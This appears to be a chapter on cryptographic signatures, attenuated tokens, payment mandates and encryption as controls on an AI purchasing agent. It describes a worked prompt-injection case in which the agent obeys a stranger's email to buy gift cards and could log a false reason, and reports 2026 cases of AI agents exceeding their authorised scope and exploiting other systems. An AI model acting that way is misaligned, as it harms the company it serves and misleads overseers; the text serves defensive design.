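According to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the signers saw what appeared to be a routine internal transfer but were approving a request that gave attackers control of the wallet. The attackers had altered the interface after compromising a Safe{Wallet} developer's machine. Bybit (2025), in its notice on the day of the theft, likewise described a scheduled transfer and a "masked" signing interface. Bybit put the loss at more than $1.5 billion, Rivas and colleagues at more than $1.4 billion, and the FBI's *North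 Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) at approximately $1.5 billion. The theft was the largest in cryptocurrency on record until the Binance theft, which The Block's *Binance* puts at about four times the size.

Six days after the attack, Bybit (2025) announced that two outside firms, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign of a compromise in its infrastructure. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published a statement from the wallet's team that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in its smart contracts. Both claims are consistent with the rest of the evidence. The attackers did not need to forge a signature or break the contract, because it was written to execute any transaction with three valid signatures. They submitted the transaction themselves, which Safe's contracts allowed anyone to do once the signatures were in place.

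The signers could have been more careful. Rivas and colleagues write that the signers trusted what the interface displayed and signed without carefully checking the contents. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they did not verify the full details on the hardware device that held their keys. But the details were hard to read, and Bybit had made a genuine transfer of a similar form in January. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) puts more of the blame on the organisation, which had too few independent ways to check a transaction before approval. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* notes that auditors had reviewed the underlying contract but not the approval interface.

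Three people took part, which satisfied the two-person rule. They agreed to an ordinary transfer, but their keys signed something else.

### Repudiation in cryptography and in law

Cryptographers often say that digital signatures provide *non-repudiation*. When two parties share one secret key, either could have produced an authenticated message, so an outsider can't tell which one did. A digital signature needs a secret key that only one party is supposed to hold. If the manager's signature verifies, she can't convincingly tell an auditor that her key never signed the order. She can still say that someone else used the key or that her screen showed a different order.

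Legal non-repudiation is about whether the law will hold her to the document. The EU's main law on electronic signatures is the eIDAS Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). Article 25 bars courts from rejecting a signature as evidence solely because it is electronic or falls short of the Regulation's highest grade, the *qualified electronic signature*. A qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The UK kept both rules in its own version of Article 25, so they apply to the Leeds company.

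A qualified signature requires a signing device that meets set security standards and a certificate, issued by a supervised provider, that links the key to a named person. The signer must also be able to keep the key under her sole control with a high level of confidence. These requirements go beyond the mathematics and make it much harder for her to claim that somebody else signed.

But people can dispute handwritten signatures, so they can also dispute electronic signatures that are treated as equivalent. A signer may argue that someone coerced her or lied about what the document was. The Regulation leaves the validity of contracts to other law. It forbids a qualified signing device from altering the data or preventing the signer from seeing it before she signs, but it doesn't require proof that she looked.

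The law can also be stricter with signers than the cryptography justifies. English law generally holds people to contracts they signed without reading, unless fraud or misrepresentation led them to sign. It does this largely to protect those who rely on signatures, so a signature can bind someone who didn't understand the contract at all.

An AI agent can't make a qualified signature in its own right, because the Regulation reserves signatures for natural persons. A company can use an *electronic seal* instead. A qualified seal creates a legal presumption that the data are intact and came from the company. If the Leeds agent had put a qualified seal on the gift card order, supplier A could more easily show where the order came from, but the seal would not show that the company wanted gift cards.

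### Better displays

The natural response to Bybit is to give signers a trustworthy screen and a readable description of the transaction, a goal security engineers call "what you see is what you sign". The goal is worth pursuing. Rivas and colleagues think a hardware wallet, a small device that stores keys and has its own display, can protect a signer even when an attacker fully controls her laptop.

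The signer also has to understand what the display shows. A format called EIP-712 lets Ethereum wallets present the fields of a message under readable names instead of as one long string. According to Rivas and colleagues, it could not make Bybit's transaction clear, because the dangerous instruction was nested inside one of the fields and the format doesn't decode nested instructions. They suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler contract that could make only the kinds of transfer it needed, so that a wallet could have displayed its messages in full.

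Making fields readable doesn't guarantee that signers will check them either. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When reviewing a request, 78 per cent checked the amount and 71 per cent the recipient's address, but few looked at fields such as the expiry time. In a second study, 30 participants viewed simulated requests. Forty per cent were willing to sign one that gave another party unlimited permission to spend their tokens, only one person fewer than the 43 per cent who were willing to sign an ordinary spending request.

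Qin and Duan then built a tool that translates requests into plain language, with coloured risk warnings, and tested it on 128 wallet users. Half used the tool and half used a copy of a standard wallet screen. Those with the tool were better at telling risky requests from safe ones and reported less mental effort. This is evidence that better explanations help, although the participants had no money at stake and knew they were in a study about signing. The experiment also did not test what happens when an attacker controls the tool, as the Bybit attackers controlled the interface.

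Some systems bind the approval to the transaction's details instead of relying on a person to notice a change. European payment rules require *dynamic linking*, which makes the code that approves a payment specific to the amount and the payee, so the code becomes invalid if either changes. Syed and colleagues propose extending the idea to cryptocurrency withdrawals. A separate service would record what the customer confirmed. Independent signers would then work out what the proposed transaction does and refuse to sign if it differs from that record or if any effect is unclear.

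The researchers' prototype rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones in a test with synthetic data, but it did not parse real transactions. When they deliberately compromised the service that records the customer's wishes, malicious requests passed, and only a separate spending limit contained the damage. They also do not claim that the protocol stops a customer from knowingly approving an attacker's address.

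Better displays and independent checks can do a lot to ensure that the signed transaction is the one the signer had in mind, but they can't show that she had a good reason for it or the right to approve it.

### When the AI agent signs

In purchase 2, the Leeds agent obeys the stranger's email and signs the gift card order with its own key. The signature is valid, and nobody stole the key. In the forgery game, the email would count as a request for a signature.

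Bybit's signers had a false picture of the transaction, whereas the agent had accurate information about the gift cards it was ordering, how much they cost and where they would go. Its mistake was to treat the stranger's email as an instruction from the company, and a perfect display of the order would not have corrected that. Dynamic linking wouldn't have helped either, because the amount and payee were the ones the agent chose.

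A human reviewer might well notice gift cards going to an unfamiliar address, but the manager never sees this order because it is below the £1,500 threshold. The company could ask her to approve every order, but that would remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and she might soon start approving orders without reading them.

Signatures are more useful if the company applies them to the instructions as well as the orders. Suppose separate software passes a purchase request to the agent only if an authorised employee has signed it. The software would reject the stranger's email. However, the agent still has to read quotes, invoices and product pages, and any of these could contain text that it follows by mistake. The purchasing server could require a signed request for each order and compare the two. This would catch an order for gift cards when the request was for paper, but not an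 employee who signs a request for gift cards that she means to keep. Delegation tokens, which are signed permissions that one party passes to another, can limit what the agent's key can be used for.

### Signed logs

Companies also sign records of what their agents do. In a *hash-chained* log, each entry includes a digest that depends on everything before it. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, its digest is

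*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Each evening, the company signs the latest digest and sends it to an auditor. If someone later changes Tuesday's order from gift cards to paper, Tuesday's digest and every digest after it change.

To escape detection, the forger would need a different log that ends in the same digest. If both logs had the same number of entries, tracing them back from the end would lead to a point where different inputs to the hash function gave the same output. Finding two such inputs would break the function's collision resistance.

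The auditor's copy of the digest matters as much as the chain, because without it, whoever holds the company's signing key could rewrite the entire log, recompute each digest and sign the new version. They could also delete the last few entries, and the remaining chain would still verify. Even with the auditor's copy, the log shows only that nobody has changed the recorded entries since that digest was sent. It can't show that the agent recorded everything it did or that the entries were accurate.

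An unaltered log of the gift card purchase would contain the stranger's email, followed by the agent's order and a valid signature. An investigator could use it to work out what went wrong. But if the agent had also written "staff rewards, requested by the manager" as its reason, the log would preserve that false explanation as securely as the rest.

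## How signed permissions are delegated and narrowed

If the Leeds agent's key can sign any order, a stranger who fools the agent can order anything. The company can limit the damage by giving the agent a token, which is protected data that the purchasing server accepts only for certain orders. The agent may also need to pass the token to other programs. *Attenuation* means passing on a permission that can be narrower than the original but never wider. Attenuated tokens come closer than any other cryptographic mechanism to "never exceed your authority", because each token contains its limits and keeps them when it is passed on.

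### Building a macaroon

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token designed to be as easy to use as a web cookie but carry its own restrictions. It relies on a *message authentication code*, or MAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short tag. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the tag for a new message. Unlike a signature scheme, a MAC uses the same secret key to make and check tags.

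The purchasing server keeps a secret root key *k* and builds the Leeds agent's macaroon in four steps:

1. T₀ = MAC(*k*, "Leeds agent, May")
2. T₁ = MAC(T₀, "supplier is A, B or C")
3. T₂ = MAC(T₁, "month's total, including this order, is at most £5,000")
4. T₃ = MAC(T₂, "amount is below £1,500")

Each tag becomes the key for the next. The server gives the agent the four messages and the last tag, T₃, but not the earlier tags. Birgisson and colleagues call the restrictions *caveats*.

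When the agent places an order, it includes the macaroon. The server starts from *k*, recomputes the chain and compares the final tag with the one it received. If they match, it tests each caveat against the order.

Suppose the agent wants a helper program to buy paper and nothing else. It computes T₄ = MAC(T₃, "item is paper") and gives the helper all five messages and T₄, but not T₃. It can do this without contacting the server. To remove the paper restriction or change "paper" to "gift cards", the helper would need T₃, and a secure MAC doesn't reveal the key that produced a tag. For the same reason, the agent can't recover T₂ and drop the £1,500 limit. But the agent still has T₃, so the paper restriction limits only the helper.

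Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it, which is a risk when the holder is an AI agent that a stranger might persuade to reveal it. The server can reduce the risk with caveats that make the macaroon expire within seconds or work only from a particular network address.

### What the chain guarantees

*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) defines the security of macaroons as a game. The adversary can ask the challenger to issue macaroons, add caveats to them, and reveal any of the results. It wins if it produces a valid macaroon that does not extend one it has seen. If it has seen only the helper's five-message macaroon, a valid four-message version counts as a forgery. The adversary represents any number of holders who pool what they know. López-Alt proved that, for several constructions built from secure components, an efficient adversary wins with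 only negligible probability.

The guarantee also has a simple description in terms of sets. Write A(*c*) for the set of orders that satisfy caveat *c* at a given moment. A macaroon with caveats *c*₁ to *c*ₙ accepts only the orders in all of those sets, so adding another caveat gives

A(*c*₁) ∩ … ∩ A(*c*ₙ) ∩ A(*c*ₙ₊₁) ⊆ A(*c*₁) ∩ … ∩ A(*c*ₙ).

Adding a caveat can shrink the set of accepted orders but can't expand it. This holds only if the server treats every caveat as a further condition. Slides by Madden (2024) on combining macaroons with OAuth, a widely used permission standard, give the example of a token with several expiry times, where the earliest applies. If the server used the most recently added time instead, any holder could extend the token's life by adding a later one.

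An agent holding two macaroons can make only the requests that one or the other permits, but those requests can combine to do something neither grant was meant to allow. For example, an agent with one token for reading the company's bank details and another for emailing outsiders can send the details to a stranger. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, lists this kind of combination among the ways delegation fails.

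Birgisson and colleagues write that caveats can restrict "for what purpose" a service grants access. But the server can test only what the request and its context contain. If an agent that has been fooled fills in the purpose, it can enter "office supplies" on an order for gift cards.

### Adding the manager's approval

The original rule allows an order if it is below £1,500 *or* the manager approves it. Every caveat in a macaroon must hold, so the server can express the "or" by issuing two macaroons. One is the token already described, and the other replaces the £1,500 caveat with a requirement for the manager's approval. Both count towards the same monthly total.

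Birgisson and colleagues call this kind of requirement a *third-party caveat*, because somebody other than the server decides whether it holds. It works as follows:

1. The purchasing server picks a fresh random key *r*. It encrypts *r*, together with the condition "the manager approves", so that only the company's approval service can read them.
2. It encrypts a second copy of *r* using the macaroon's current tag, adds both encrypted items to the macaroon as a caveat, and computes the next tag.
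3. The agent sends the first encrypted item to the approval service, which decrypts it and asks the manager.
4. If she approves, the service uses *r* as the root key of a new, short macaroon, called a *discharge*, and sends it to the agent.
5. The agent ties the discharge to its main macaroon by hashing their tags together, and sends both with the order.
6. The purchasing server recomputes the main chain, uses the intermediate tag to recover *r*, and checks the discharge.

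The approval service should add its own caveats to the discharge that name the exact order and set a short expiry time. Without them, the agent could use her approval for £1,800 of chairs on every other large order that month.

### Why a monthly total needs shared memory

Unlike the other caveats, the £5,000 cap requires the server to know the month's spending so far as well as the order. If the agent supplied the spending figure, it could always report zero, so the server has to keep the running total itself.

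That works if every order passes through one purchasing server. Now suppose the company wants suppliers to check tokens themselves. They can't check an ordinary macaroon without the root key, and anyone with the root key could mint new macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues describe a public-key version that avoids this problem. But if A, B and C each check a public-key token and record only their own sales, each will accept up to £5,000 in orders, so together they could accept £15,000 even though every signature and local check is correct.

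The company could instead set a separate limit for each supplier. To guarantee the cap, the three limits must total no more than £5,000. But if the rule lets the agent spend the whole budget at any one supplier, each limit would have to be £5,000. No set of separate limits can meet both requirements, so the suppliers need a shared record of the agent's spending.

Even a single company can get this wrong if it runs two copies of its server. Suppose the month's total is £4,000 and two £900 orders arrive at once. Each copy reads £4,000, calculates £4,900 and accepts its order, which brings the real total to £5,800. In *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) proposes a protocol to prevent this. A single shared store reserves the money for an order, so no other order can claim it, and records it as spent once the order goes through. If the supplier's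 reply never arrives and nobody can tell whether the order succeeded, the store counts the money as spent.

Schrock's protocol also transfers budgets instead of copying them. If the agent gives its helper £1,000 to spend, its own remaining budget falls by £1,000. This is necessary because giving each helper a narrower token doesn't limit what the helpers spend in total. Without the transfer, the agent could use its £5,000 budget to give two helpers £3,000 each, and they could spend £6,000 between them.

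The protocol is an early proposal from a company that works on such systems. Schrock posted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has not adopted it as a standard. The argument about shared memory doesn't depend on adoption, because a signature fixes the size of the budget but only a record of spending shows how much is left.

### The four purchases with a token

Like the original check, the macaroon allows the paper, the gift cards and all four desk orders, and blocks the mops. But the macaroon's limits also apply to any helper program that receives it.

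Attenuation can improve on the gift card result if the company narrows the token for each task. When an employee asks for paper, separate software could add the caveats "item is paper", "deliver to the Leeds office" and "amount is at most £1,000" to the token. The agent would then have no permission to buy gift cards, whatever the stranger wrote. The software has to add the caveats before the agent reads its email, and the agent must not hold the wider token. If the agent chose its own caveats after reading the stranger's message, it might write "item is gift cards".

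For the desks, a caveat could instead require approval once the day's orders from one supplier reach £1,500, provided the server keeps a daily total. The agent could still spread the desk orders over four days, or buy two each from suppliers A and B. The company can keep adding conditions, but each one will also restrict some unrelated purchases.

The mop example shows the main difference between attenuation and the law of agency. A human buyer's authority can extend beyond the listed suppliers when an act is incidental to what the company wants, whereas a macaroon's holder can never add supplier D, because only someone with the power to issue new tokens can do that. The company could prepare for emergencies by issuing a separate token for purchases of up to £50 from any supplier with the manager's approval, but this would help only if she could be reached on Saturday.

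### OAuth and its extensions

Most online services use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives a token with one or more *scopes*, which are labels such as "read orders" or "place orders". The service that defines a scope decides what it covers. A "place orders" scope could allow both a £900 order for paper and a £90,000 order for gold, unless the service applies other limits.

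RFC 9396, a 2023 standard called Rich Authorization Requests, replaces the labels with structured details. An application might ask for permission to pay €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The server can show those details to the user, and the service that makes the payment can enforce them. A field can also describe the reason for the payment, but the signature only protects that text from being changed.

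RFC 8693, a 2020 standard called Token Exchange, lets a program trade one token for another when it passes work on. The new token can name both the user and the program now acting for the user, and it can list earlier programs in the chain. A service may consider the current program when deciding access, but not the earlier ones, which are listed only for information. The authorisation server decides what the new token permits and can narrow the permission at each exchange. This narrowing depends on the server's policy, whereas a macaroon's chain of tags enforces it.

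Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well but has no way to verify a long chain of delegations or match its scopes to what an agent can do. An agent's abilities can also change after it receives a credential. In an example from Zhou's *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent is certified to write and test code, then gains a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its old certificate remains valid under existing systems.

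Zhou's proposed certificate contains a hash of the agent's full set of tools, so adding or changing a tool invalidates it. When one agent delegates to another, limits such as access levels, permitted models and request rates can only stay the same or get stricter, and each agent can create fewer further levels of delegation than the one above it. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the tool's public description, so a vendor could change what the tool does without changing the hash. The Leeds agent's tools didn't change when it bought the gift cards, so its certificate would have remained valid. Zhou's design includes tamper-evident records that help investigators trace such attacks afterwards.

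### Payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let AI agents pay on a user's behalf using signed *mandates*. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, a checkout mandate shows a merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

If the user is present, she approves the final purchase and payment directly. If she is away, the process has three stages:

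1. She signs *open* mandates, which state conditions such as permitted items and a budget and include the agent's public key. A copied mandate is therefore useless to anyone who lacks the agent's secret key.
2. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs *closed* mandates for the exact basket and payment. Each contains a hash that ties it to the merchant's signed checkout details.
3. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and test the purchase against the conditions that she signed.

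AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary fixed code must carry out these checks, and the screen on which the user approves a mandate must not depend on a language model. Even with these precautions, the agent drafts the conditions that the user signs. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent repeats its understanding of the request and asks for approval. A computer can easily check "no more than $1,000", but "close to the main stage" must either become a list of seating blocks or be left for somebody to interpret.

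A signed mandate is evidence that the user approved a set of conditions on a screen, though AP2 goes further and describes it as proof of her intent. If the agent turned "close to the main stage" into blocks 1 to 12, and she didn't know that block 12 was behind a pillar, the mandate would still permit seats in block 12.

AP2 also has a version of the shared-memory problem. Under AP2, an agent is not supposed to present an open mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected. This rule is meant to stop an agent from using one mandate for several purchases, but it relies on the agent to comply. A verifier can enforce it only if it knows about earlier uses. Farigate, which sells software for checking agents' actions, states in its documentation that its product records AP2's budget and recurrence conditions but does not yet enforce them across several payments.

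Mastercard released a related specification, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. Legal Context Protocol describes it as a joint project with Google in which the card issuer signs a layer linking the consumer to a payment method, and the consumer signs another containing the limits. When the agent acts alone, a further layer records its choices. According to the project's introduction, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the consumer can instead review and confirm the final values herself, and the agent then only forwards them.

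A draft posted at the IETF points out that Verifiable Intent's existing conditions describe the transaction but not the circumstances around it. The draft proposes conditions such as whether a venue is open. The Leeds company could use one to permit emergency purchases from D when A, B and C are closed. The company would have to think of that exception in advance and find a trustworthy source for the suppliers' opening hours.

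The following table compares what the signed fields can establish, assuming that the signatures are valid and the right parties hold the keys.

| Signed field | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope for placing orders | The application may place orders | Which orders the user wants |
| Actor in a Token Exchange token | Which program is acting for the user | Whether the user wanted this act |
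| Amount and payee in a Rich Authorization Request | The limits on the payment | Whether there is a good reason to pay |
| Items in an open checkout mandate | Which goods the user approved in advance | Whether they match what she asked for |
| Checkout hash in a closed payment mandate | Which basket the payment is for | Whether she would want that basket |
| Consumer's limits in Verifiable Intent | The bounds that she set | Whether she would want a particular purchase within them |

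Both payment systems are still new. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups are still developing it. *AP2* (2026), a guide from the software company Lumar, described the system's adoption in late July as "early pilots", with nothing yet independently measured. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it does not yet cover the chains for which attenuation is most useful.

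### Narrowing across organisations

A macaroon's guarantee depends on one server interpreting every caveat. Suppose the Leeds company grants permission to buy "office supplies" and its agent narrows this to "stationery" before passing the token to a buying service. The company's catalogue lists only paper and pens under stationery, but Supplier C's also lists gift cards. The buying service can then use the narrower token to buy gift cards, which the company's original grant didn't cover.

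In terms of sets, write L(*c*) for the orders that the Leeds company takes caveat *c* to allow, and C(*c*) for those that supplier C takes it to allow. The mathematics guarantees that

C("office supplies") ∩ C("stationery") ⊆ C("office supplies").

It doesn't guarantee that the orders on the left are all in L("office supplies"), the set the company meant. The signature protects the words as they pass between organisations, but not their meanings. Bucci and Lu warn that organisations may therefore enforce the same limits inconsistently.

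The obvious solution is a shared list of product codes, with an agreed rule for deciding whether one set of codes is narrower than another. Schrock's protocol requires such a rule and allows three answers when software compares two permissions: no broader, broader, or undecided. The software must refuse if the answer is undecided, for example because it lacks the exact definitions or because the definitions provide no way to compare the two terms.

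Comparing each permission with the one before it may still not be enough. Suppose a rule treats a new spending limit as "no broader" if it is within £10 of the previous one. A limit could then rise from £100 to £110, £120 and £130, passing every comparison. Schrock therefore allows software to claim that permissions have not broadened across a whole chain only if the comparison rule is known to be transitive, meaning that if X is no broader than Y and Y is no broader than Z, then X is no broader than Z. A rule that compares subsets of a fixed list of product codes satisfies this condition.

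A shared vocabulary works well for amounts, dates and barcodes. It's much harder to agree on what terms such as "reasonable", "urgent" or "suitable for the office" mean, and a dispute about authority may depend on them.

### Authority in computer security

Computer scientists often use "authority" in a different sense from lawyers. In his 2006 doctoral thesis *Robust Composition*, Mark Miller distinguished a program's permissions, which cover what it can do directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs.

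Suppose the Leeds agent has no permission to edit the list of suppliers but can submit a form to the accounts software, which adds any supplier named on the form. The agent still has authority, in the computer-security sense, to change the list. It could add D and then buy from D with a valid token. To find everything an agent can bring about, the company would have to examine every program the agent can influence, and no method can do this for every possible system.

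Neither kind of authority implies the other. When the stranger's email arrived, the agent had authority in the computer-security sense to buy gift cards, but a human buyer in its place would have had no legal authority to do so. The mops may have been the reverse case, in which a human buyer would have had legal authority but the agent lacked authority in the computer-security sense.

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes how such a mismatch can cause harm. The company Tymshare ran a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer shared by its customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory contained the company's billing file. A customer named that file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did,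 so it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy for two parties, and it used Tymshare's permission to carry out a customer's request. Hardy proposed having the customer supply a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer couldn't supply a capability for the billing file, so the compiler couldn't have overwritten it on the customer's behalf.

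In the gift card purchase, likewise, the stranger supplied the request and the agent supplied the company's permission. The order would have failed if the stranger had needed to send a token for gift cards with his email. This solution is harder to apply to an AI agent because a language model reads its instructions, emails and product pages together as text. If the agent holds the company's token and decides when to use it, a convincing email can still lead it to use the token for the stranger. Bucci calls this "confused deputy 2.0". Keeping the token in separate software that releases it only for an authorised employee's request restores much of Hardy's protection.

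### Agents that exceeded their mandate in 2026

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 122 runs in which it looked for AI agents exceeding their instructions. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, about 8 per cent of the total. In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. These tests show that agents can exceed their authority, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

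A better credential stops an unsanctioned action only if the action needs a permission that the credential withholds and the agent can't get around the check. It would stop an agent with read-only permission from deleting a file, but it wouldn't stop an agent with permission to delete files from deleting the wrong one.

Bucci describes a case in which an AI agent and a human wrote a formal draft for the IETF and submitted it through an open pathway on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without the working group's authorisation. The system recorded a submission from a valid contributor. If the pathway had required a token from the working group for each formal submission, it would have refused the draft, but the process would also have been less open to everyone else.

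In another of Bucci's examples, a system signed a set of permissions and the request made under them separately, and an attacker attached a different request to valid permissions. The flaw was in the credentials themselves, and the designers fixed it by using a single signature to cover both the permissions and the request.

Bucci also notes that AI agents have exceeded their authorisation by finding and exploiting weaknesses in other systems. A narrower token wouldn't prevent that if the weakness let the agent avoid presenting a token, but it could still limit the damage if the next system the agent reached made its own check. OpenAI's customers could use narrow tokens to restrict a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would be relying on them to contain a model that OpenAI itself had found unreliable at staying within its limits.

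## What encryption controls and what it leaves open

A token restricts an agent only while a server checks it, so attackers who take over the server can read whatever it stores without one. Encryption protects the data itself by turning a message (the *plaintext*) into a *ciphertext* that only someone with the right key can turn back. The Leeds company could therefore keep its suppliers' confidential price lists on a rented server and still control who reads them.

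### What a ciphertext hides

An encryption scheme has to hide partial information about a message as well as the whole message. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, give the example of a card game played over the telephone, where working out even the colour of an encrypted card would spoil the game. They therefore required that anyone who can efficiently compute something about the plaintext with the ciphertext can also efficiently compute it without the ciphertext. Cryptographers call this property *semantic security*.

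Under semantic security, a ciphertext gives an efficient adversary only a negligible advantage in guessing any function of the message, such as whether A's price list offers a ream of paper for less than £4. If 70 per cent of price lists in the trade do, an outsider who has seen nothing can guess "yes" and be right 70 per cent of the time. Seeing the ciphertext would let an efficient adversary improve on that figure by only a negligible amount.

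The word "semantic" here refers to what someone can compute about a plaintext, not to the meaning of a rule. *Semantic Security*, a Stony Brook University page on the theorem, gives "the last bit of the plaintext is 0" as a typical property. A semantically secure scheme can hide the company's purchasing policy, but it does not determine whether gift cards count as office supplies.

Encryption, like a commitment, must include randomness. Otherwise, an outsider could encrypt every likely price and look for a match. In Goldwasser and Micali's first scheme, the receiver publishes the product *n* of two secret primes and a suitable number *y* that is not a square modulo *n*. To send a 1, the sender picks a random *r* and sends the remainder of *r*² after division by *n*. To send a 0, she sends the remainder of *y* · *r*² instead.

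With primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77 and *y* can be 6. If *r* is 2, a 1 becomes 4 and a 0 becomes 24. If *r* is 10, they become 23 and 61. The receiver divides the number by 7 and checks the remainder, which is 1, 2 or 4 for a square. The numbers 4 and 23 leave 4 and 2, so they stand for 1, while 24 and 61 leave 3 and 5, so they stand for 0. For a large *n*, nobody knows an efficient way to tell encrypted 1s from encrypted 0s without the primes, and the security proof assumes that there isn't one.

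### An access policy as a formula

The company may not know the name of everyone who should see a price list. Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, let the person encrypting a file attach a formula over *attributes*, which are labels such as a department or an office. Each user's secret key contains that user's attributes, and it opens the file only if they satisfy the formula. For the price lists, the formula might be

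(purchasing **and** Leeds) **or** auditor.

| Key holder | Attributes in the key | Purchasing and Leeds? | Auditor? | Can decrypt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds purchasing agent | purchasing, Leeds | Yes | No | Yes |
| York buyer | purchasing, York | No | No | No |
| Leeds receptionist | reception, Leeds | No | No | No |
| Outside auditor | auditor | No | Yes | Yes |

The scheme enforces the formula by dividing a secret number *s* that unlocks the file. An "or" passes *s* to both branches, so either branch is enough. An "and" splits *s* using a straight line, much like the threshold signatures described earlier. Suppose *s* is 6 and the arithmetic keeps remainders after division by 11. The line *f*(*z*) = 6 + 4*z* gives "purchasing" the piece *f*(1) = 10 and "Leeds" the piece *f*(2) = 3. Someone with both pieces can compute 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 6.

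The York buyer and the Leeds receptionist have both attributes between them, so the scheme must also stop them from pooling their keys. It builds a different random multiplier into each person's key. If the Leeds agent's multiplier is 5, its pieces become 6 and 4, which combine to 2 × 6 − 4 = 8. This equals 5 × 6 after reduction, and another part of the agent's key cancels the 5. If the York buyer's multiplier is 2 and the receptionist's is 3, their two pieces both become 9 and combine to 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. Neither key works on this result, because cancelling the buyer's multiplier requires 2 × 6, which reduces to 1, and cancelling the receptionist's requires 3 × 6, which reduces to 7. The real scheme does this arithmetic in exponents, which keeps the pieces and multipliers hidden.

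In the security game, the adversary may collect any number of keys, as long as none of them satisfies the formula alone, and still can't tell which of two equal-length messages the challenger encrypted. Bethencourt and colleagues proved this for attackers who treat the underlying mathematics as a black box. A later paper also called *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Waters, 2008) gave constructions whose proofs don't need that restriction.

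These formulas can use "and", "or" and "at least *k* of", but not "not", so an extra attribute can never take access away. This makes it awkward to express a rule such as "anyone in purchasing except people with shares in a supplier". *Attribute-Based Encryption with Non-Monotonic Access Structures* (Ostrovsky, Sahai and Waters, 2007) addresses this limitation. Bethencourt and colleagues suggest the cruder solution of creating a separate attribute for the absence of each existing one. The company would then have to certify that a buyer holds no shares in a supplier, which is harder than certifying that she works in Leeds.

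### What the scheme takes on trust

In Bethencourt and colleagues' scheme, the authority that issues keys holds a master key from which it can create a key for any set of attributes, so it can read every file. It can also make mistakes. If a clerk in personnel gives the York buyer the attribute "Leeds", the encryption will let that buyer read files meant for Leeds buyers.

A person's attributes may also change. Boneh, Sahai and Waters ask in *Functional Encryption* what happens when someone receives credentials long after a file was encrypted. Attribute-based encryption handles this well. For example, an auditor hired in June can open a list encrypted in May. It has more trouble when someone leaves, because the person encrypting a file cannot check whether a matching key has been withdrawn.

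Bethencourt and colleagues propose putting an expiry date in each key, so that a key opens a file only if the key expires on or after the day the file was encrypted. Suppose a Leeds buyer moves to York on 10 May with a key that expires on 31 May. She can read new Leeds lists for three more weeks, and in December her key will still open any list encrypted by 31 May that she can obtain. Keys that expire sooner would reduce the time she can read new lists, but they would have to be issued more often and would still open old lists.

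Once the agent has decrypted a price list, encryption no longer controls it. The agent might open A's list to compare quotes, then forward it to B after reading an email from a stranger. The company could release the decrypted list only to code identified by attestation, a signed report from protected hardware, but it would still have to decide what that code may do with the list.

### Purpose limitation

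Suppose the lists also contain the names and mobile numbers of the suppliers' sales staff. These are personal data, so under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, the company may collect them only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in ways "incompatible with those purposes". The UK has its own version of the rule. Calling a salesperson about a late delivery fits the purpose for which the company obtained the number, but selling the number to a marketing firm almost certainly doesn't, even though the agent decrypts the same number in both cases.

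The GDPR doesn't define "purpose". Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, do. They say that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for satisfying that purpose as well as possible. To make this precise, they give each action *a* in each situation *s* a score *r*(*s*, *a*) for how well it serves the purpose. A plan σ chooses an action for every situation, and its value is

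V(σ, *s*) = *r*(*s*, σ(*s*)) + γ Σ Pr(*s*′ | *s*, σ(*s*)) · V(σ, *s*′),

where the sum runs over the situations *s*′ that might come next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later benefits count for less. A plan is for the purpose if no other plan has a higher value and it contains no redundant actions.

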